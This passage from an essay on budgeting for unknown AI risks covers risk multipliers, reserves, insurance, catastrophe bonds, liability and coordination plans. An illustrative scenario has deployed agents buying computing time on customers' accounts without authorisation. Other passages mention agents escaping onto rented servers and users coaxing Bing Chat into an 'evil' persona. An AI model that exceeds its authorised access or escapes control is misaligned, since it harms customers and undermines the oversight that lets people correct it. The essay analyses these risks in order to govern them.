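| Time: 60 unscheduled days before each wider release | The head of safety, only for investigating surprises | The 60 days start again if an investigation takes more than 20 of them or leads to a change in the model |
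| Response capacity: 20 investigators and a one-hour withdrawal | The manager on duty, without asking anyone | Access stays as it is until all 20 are free again and the company has passed a withdrawal drill |
| Money: $500 million | An independent trustee | The company refills the fund within six months and does not widen access until it has |

Nobody listed in the middle column runs the product or earns a bonus from its sales. The manager on duty can withdraw the product without permission because a mistaken withdrawal loses a few hours of business, while a late one could let the damage spread.

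Forty days after the release, agents at several firms start buying extra computing time on their customers' accounts to finish their tasks. The sums are small, but nobody had listed this behaviour. The manager sends 12 investigators, and the 90-day count starts again.

The invented company now has to add the behaviour to the list. According to Collman and colleagues, the petroleum industry has a procedure for this. A risk counts as "unknown" if the institution did not expect it, even if some employee did. Investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into known ones. Managers must then either formally accept each known risk or plan to reduce it. For the new behaviour, the company adds 0.02% for the release to selected firms and 0.05% for a general release. With K at 5, the totals rise to 0.70% and 1.75%, so the limited release can continue but a general release is further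 from being allowed.

Over the next six months engineers remove the cause, limit what agents can spend and check customers' identities more carefully. Some of these measures also reduce risks that were already on the list. The known risk of a general release falls to 0.19%, and multiplying by 5 gives 0.95%. The company can now release the model to everyone without claiming that K has fallen. But the result is only 0.05 points below the 1% limit, and a slightly optimistic estimate anywhere in the list could account for that gap, so the outside reviewer should check the figures first.

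### Does the method transfer to AI?

No AI developer could fill in that table with much confidence. Developers rarely express known risks as probabilities, so there is often no figure to multiply by K. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't even list misuse scenarios systematically. A board could ask its staff for a range instead. If they thought the known risk of a general release was between 0.05% and 2%, the total at K = 5 would be between 0.25% and 10%. The directors couldn't settle the decision from that range, but they would see that narrowing the estimate of known risk mattered more than arguing about K.

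Nobody can calculate K for AI either, because there is no agreed reference class. A suitable one would contain models whose developers made careful risk estimates before release and kept full records of harm afterwards. A developer could use its own earlier models, but there are few of them and they are less capable than the new one. There are many ordinary software releases, but most software cannot pursue a task by itself. Rockets and reactors have good records but little in common with AI.

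Any record would also go out of date quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, while insurance claims can take a year or more to yield useful data. At that rate, a year-old record describes agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as current agents can.

There is some reason to think K is higher for AI than for most rockets. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Aerospace engineers base theirs on decisions they made throughout the design, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI developers have mostly argued that a finished model is safe because they could find nothing wrong with it. A risk estimate made without understanding the design probably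 leaves out more, though nobody can say how much more.

NASA's handbook lets the multiplier K fall as flights accumulate, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A service handling a billion requests a day would complete 125 requests in about a hundredth of a second, while a company releasing four models a year would need 31 years to release 125. Repairs made rockets safer, so a completed repair may be a better unit. A developer could reduce K once surprises had become rare despite continued searching. There is no evidence yet on how rare they would have to be.

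Many copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose each of the 1,000 selected firms has a 0.1% chance of losing $2 million in a year (again, illustrative figures). If the failures are independent, the company can expect about one claim a year, and $10 million would cover the claims in more than 99.9% of years. If all the losses come from one shared flaw, the average annual loss is the same, but in one year in a thousand the company would owe $2 billion, four times its $500 million fund.

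Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud providers supply roughly 60% of the computing that agents rely on. Most application developers keep a second supplier's model ready as a backup, which reduces the danger from a flaw in one model. A backup would not help if the flaw were in a tool that all the models use, or in how the models affect one another. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into adopting an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Nobody had designed this loop, and testing a single conversation would not have revealed it.

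Much of the procedure works without a reliable K. A board can set its threshold first, calculate how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the decision, and prefer options that expose fewer people and are easier to reverse. The reserves and the rules for releasing them don't depend on K. But without a reliable K, a developer cannot honestly claim that multiplying by 5 has made its model safe, or set a date for reducing the multiplier.

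### Putting numbers on imagined disasters

A developer could add to its list of risks before doing any calculations. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing people who imagine disaster scenarios with insurance underwriters, who are used to estimating losses. The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those known only to God. The aim is to move catastrophes from the third group to the second before they happen.

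The idea comes from an American programme for terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never taken place. One request described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive caesium in the car and the direction of the wind. The proposed process for AI has these steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a disaster, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
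2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the disaster is and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also follow real incidents and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures into a new estimate of total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate, then writes another story.

The estimate in step 4 is a sum over all the observed and imagined disasters:

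expected yearly loss = sum of (yearly frequency × average damage)

An analyst who waits for a disaster to happen before allowing for it will leave out most of the disasters that have only been imagined. If π is the chance that the analyst would have allowed for an imagined disaster anyway, their estimate of the expected annual loss is too low by an average of (1 − π) × annual frequency × damage. For example, a disaster that happens once in 200 years and does $20 billion of damage adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. If π is 0.3, the analyst's estimate is too low by an average of $70 million a year.

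Carpenter and colleagues sketch one AI scenario, in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars. They look for points where someone could have intervened, such as by monitoring requests to the model or watching laboratories. But they didn't ask any underwriters to estimate the scenario's probability or cost, so the method is untested. The terrorism programme is only a partial precedent, because it asks insurers mainly for loss figures rather than probabilities, which are harder to estimate.

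The mathematics shows that leaving out imagined disasters lowers an estimate, but not that including them makes it more accurate. That depends on the underwriters' figures. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, but underwriters who share a blind spot would all be wrong in the same direction, and nobody would notice because there are no real catastrophes to compare against.

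They acknowledge several other weaknesses. Writers may favour dramatic stories or ones close to their own expertise. The basic model treats disasters as independent, although real ones tend to cluster. Criminals could learn from the published stories, and a misaligned AI could choose an action the stories had not covered. People who have written many scenarios may become too confident that few remain unwritten.

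A developer could partly check that last danger by giving the job to two teams working separately. If each team lists 20 disasters and 10 appear on both lists, a standard method from wildlife surveys estimates the total as 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 are still missing. If the teams think alike, their lists will overlap more and the estimate of what is missing will be too low, so a developer should treat that estimate as a minimum.

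### Could insurers carry the unknown part?

Insurers are moving away from AI risks. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through general and professional liability policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for American policymakers to intervene so that a proper market can develop. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

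One response is to make insurance compulsory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes this only for the few frontier developers and only for specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because the largest companies would then insure themselves. Developers might instead form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own jointly. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) argues that a mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research, because each member's money would depend on the others' conduct. Dattani and Trout both work for a company that underwrites AI risks, so they have an interest in such a market, but American nuclear operators already run a similar mutual.

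This mandate is practical because it is narrow, but that also limits its use against unknown risks, since a policy that covers only named catastrophes pays nothing for any other kind. Lawmakers could instead define the cover by the size of the loss, whatever its cause, for example by including any event in which a model does more than $1 billion of damage. Insurers would charge more for that cover, and some would refuse to offer it.

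Even then, insurance would not cover the largest losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs American nuclear accidents, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, with the government as a backstop. Trout and colleagues estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. Under a similar scheme, insurers and the industry would cover about 0.1% of the losses from an AI disaster on that scale. An insurer that would go bankrupt after either a $100 billion or a $10 trillion disaster also has little financial reason to work out which is more likely.

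In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, proposes letting people sue AI developers over "nearly catastrophic" incidents. A company that destroyed much of the economy could not pay for the damage, so the threat of being sued afterwards does little to deter it. Suppose an agent does $50 million of damage, and a court finds that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster instead. The developer would pay the $50 million plus $1 billion, the expected cost of the larger disaster.

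The court would have to estimate that 1-in-1,000 figure with no better evidence than the developer had. The proposal also works only if a smaller incident comes first and people hear about it. A developer facing a $1 billion penalty has a strong reason to hide a near miss, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped their customers conceal damaging information. Near-miss liability would therefore need a legal duty to report incidents. Some scholars would instead restrict punitive damages to make liability easier to insure.

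*Catastrophe bonds* draw on a larger pool of money. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests a version for AI in which investors receive a high rate of interest but lose their money if a predefined disaster occurs. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose similar bonds for the unpredictable behaviour of today's systems, with riskier systems paying more interest. The interest rate would give outsiders some idea of what investors believed. If investors demanded 6% a year more than a safe investment pays, they would presumably think the chance of losing everything in a given year was below 6%, since they also want a reward for taking the risk. But Trout and colleagues point out that investors know much less about the models than developers do, so someone would still have to do a costly assessment first. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance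 cover.

People disagree about whether unprecedented harms can be priced. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* reports that sceptics point to cyber insurance, which is still immature after two decades, while others think the financial products used for climate risk would work for AI. An insurer can set a price for an unprecedented harm, but that price will be a judgement with an extra charge for ignorance. It may still be more careful than a developer's own estimate, because the insurer loses money if the price is too low. This advantage disappears for disasters whose losses exceed the insurer's capital, which are the ones that worry people most.

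A developer should also not count on being able to renew its insurance after a disaster. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies. Trout and colleagues describe how airlines and builders whose contracts required terrorism cover had to stop work, and the US government eventually had to provide a backstop. The invented company's fund is smaller than an insurance policy might be, but nobody can cancel it.

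### Agreeing on responses in advance

One company's reserves may be of little use if the response depends on other organisations. If agents escape onto rented servers, the developer needs the cloud provider to shut them down, and the provider may want to hear from a government agency before cutting off a customer. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* argues that developers' frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and say little about how different organisations would act together if prevention failed. Those organisations would then be discussing how to coordinate for the first time during the crisis.

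Mengesha proposes a public registry. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard form. Each plan would state what event would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority running the registry would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts, such as two companies relying on the same outside experts. Organisations with good plans could get easier access to government contracts. Each organisation could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the event named in its plan occurred.

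The argument draws on experiments in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. When the players did not know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even though everyone would have been better off cooperating. Mengesha thinks uncertainty about how others will respond has the same effect, so developers and governments could gain from seeing one another's plans even without a binding agreement. That may be optimistic, because a rival could see a plan to pause as an opportunity.

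Mengesha accepts that organisations might file plans they don't intend to follow, that companies might influence the choice of scenarios, and that a full registry could create false confidence. He replies to the objection about enforcement that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, and that the system could start with a few scenarios, some willing participants and regular exercises.

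The panel's scenarios would be incomplete, like any list, so some plans should start from what people would notice first. One trigger could be "An agent is running on a computer it should not have access to, and nobody knows why", which works whatever the cause turns out to be. The invented company could list its one-hour withdrawal under that trigger, along with the names of the people at each cloud provider who could carry it out.

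### Stop, slow down or build resilience?

People who agree that tests miss some dangers still disagree about what developers should do. Collman and colleagues think the unknown risk is too large for developers to proceed. Bridge builders can put a limit on the possible loss because they know that even a collapse could not kill a billion people. Collman and colleagues argue that frontier developers have no such limit, and that some outcomes may be impossible to anticipate. On this view, the invented board made its main mistake at the start, when it set a threshold for $1 billion of damage but none for human extinction.

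Those who favour pacing, such as Amodei, want development to continue with more time between steps. They would enlarge the budget's time reserve and require every developer to hold one. Their position is strongest if most surprises appear within months and rivals wait too.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to justify severe restrictions, and they warn that confining powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer measures that help across many possible futures, such as reporting incidents, strengthening defences and protecting whistleblowers. They would spend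 most of the budget on response capacity.

The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Companies stopped the agents, and the known damage was limited, which favours resilience. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its break-ins, and a company can't respond to a break-in it hasn't noticed. Resilience also fails against harm that becomes permanent before anyone can react. Mengesha thinks that prevention remains the most valuable protection against existential risk, but that response capacity is so neglected that further effort there may now achieve more.

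Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the worst surprise could be and how fast it could happen. A staged release with good reserves is reasonable if the worst surprise is likely to resemble a very bad cyberattack, but no reserve would be enough if it could kill everyone within days.

### Could an appeal to unknown risk block anything?

Critics can object that if the possibility of an unknown danger were enough to stop an AI model, it would also be enough to stop a new bridge or a vaccine. Anyone can claim that a project has a danger nobody has thought of, and the claim can't be refuted because it doesn't describe the danger.

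Carpenter and colleagues consider the related risk that a frightening story might lead a regulator to ban AI because of a greatly exaggerated estimate. They propose separating the storytellers from the underwriters, so that a sceptical underwriter could give a lurid story a probability close to zero. They admit that this fails if the underwriters are frightened too, especially early on, when there are few other estimates to balance an exaggerated one. They also warn regulators against choosing the harshest restriction merely because an exercise ended in catastrophe.

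A budget for unknown risk treats projects differently. Suppose another company wants to release a new accounting feature with a known risk of 1 in 100,000. Even multiplying that by a K of 10 gives a total of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times below the board's threshold. The AI agent faces tighter limits because of properties anyone can check, such as its novelty, the time pressure on its developers and the number of systems it can reach. The company's rules also specify what would satisfy the board. Anyone who wants a stricter limit should have to say what would satisfy them, and should be equally suspicious of the alternatives, since holding back a model that finds security flaws may also cause unknown harm.

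This reply works for losses that society could recover from, but is weaker for extinction. If a board would accept no more than a 1 in a million chance of extinction, then at K = 5 the model's known risk would have to be below 1 in 5 million, and no existing evaluation could support such a figure. The budget would block every frontier model, whatever its test results. Collman and colleagues would regard that as the correct result. Anyone who disagrees with them has to argue that extinction from the model is far less plausible than they believe, that delay is comparably dangerous, or that a higher chance of extinction is worth accepting.
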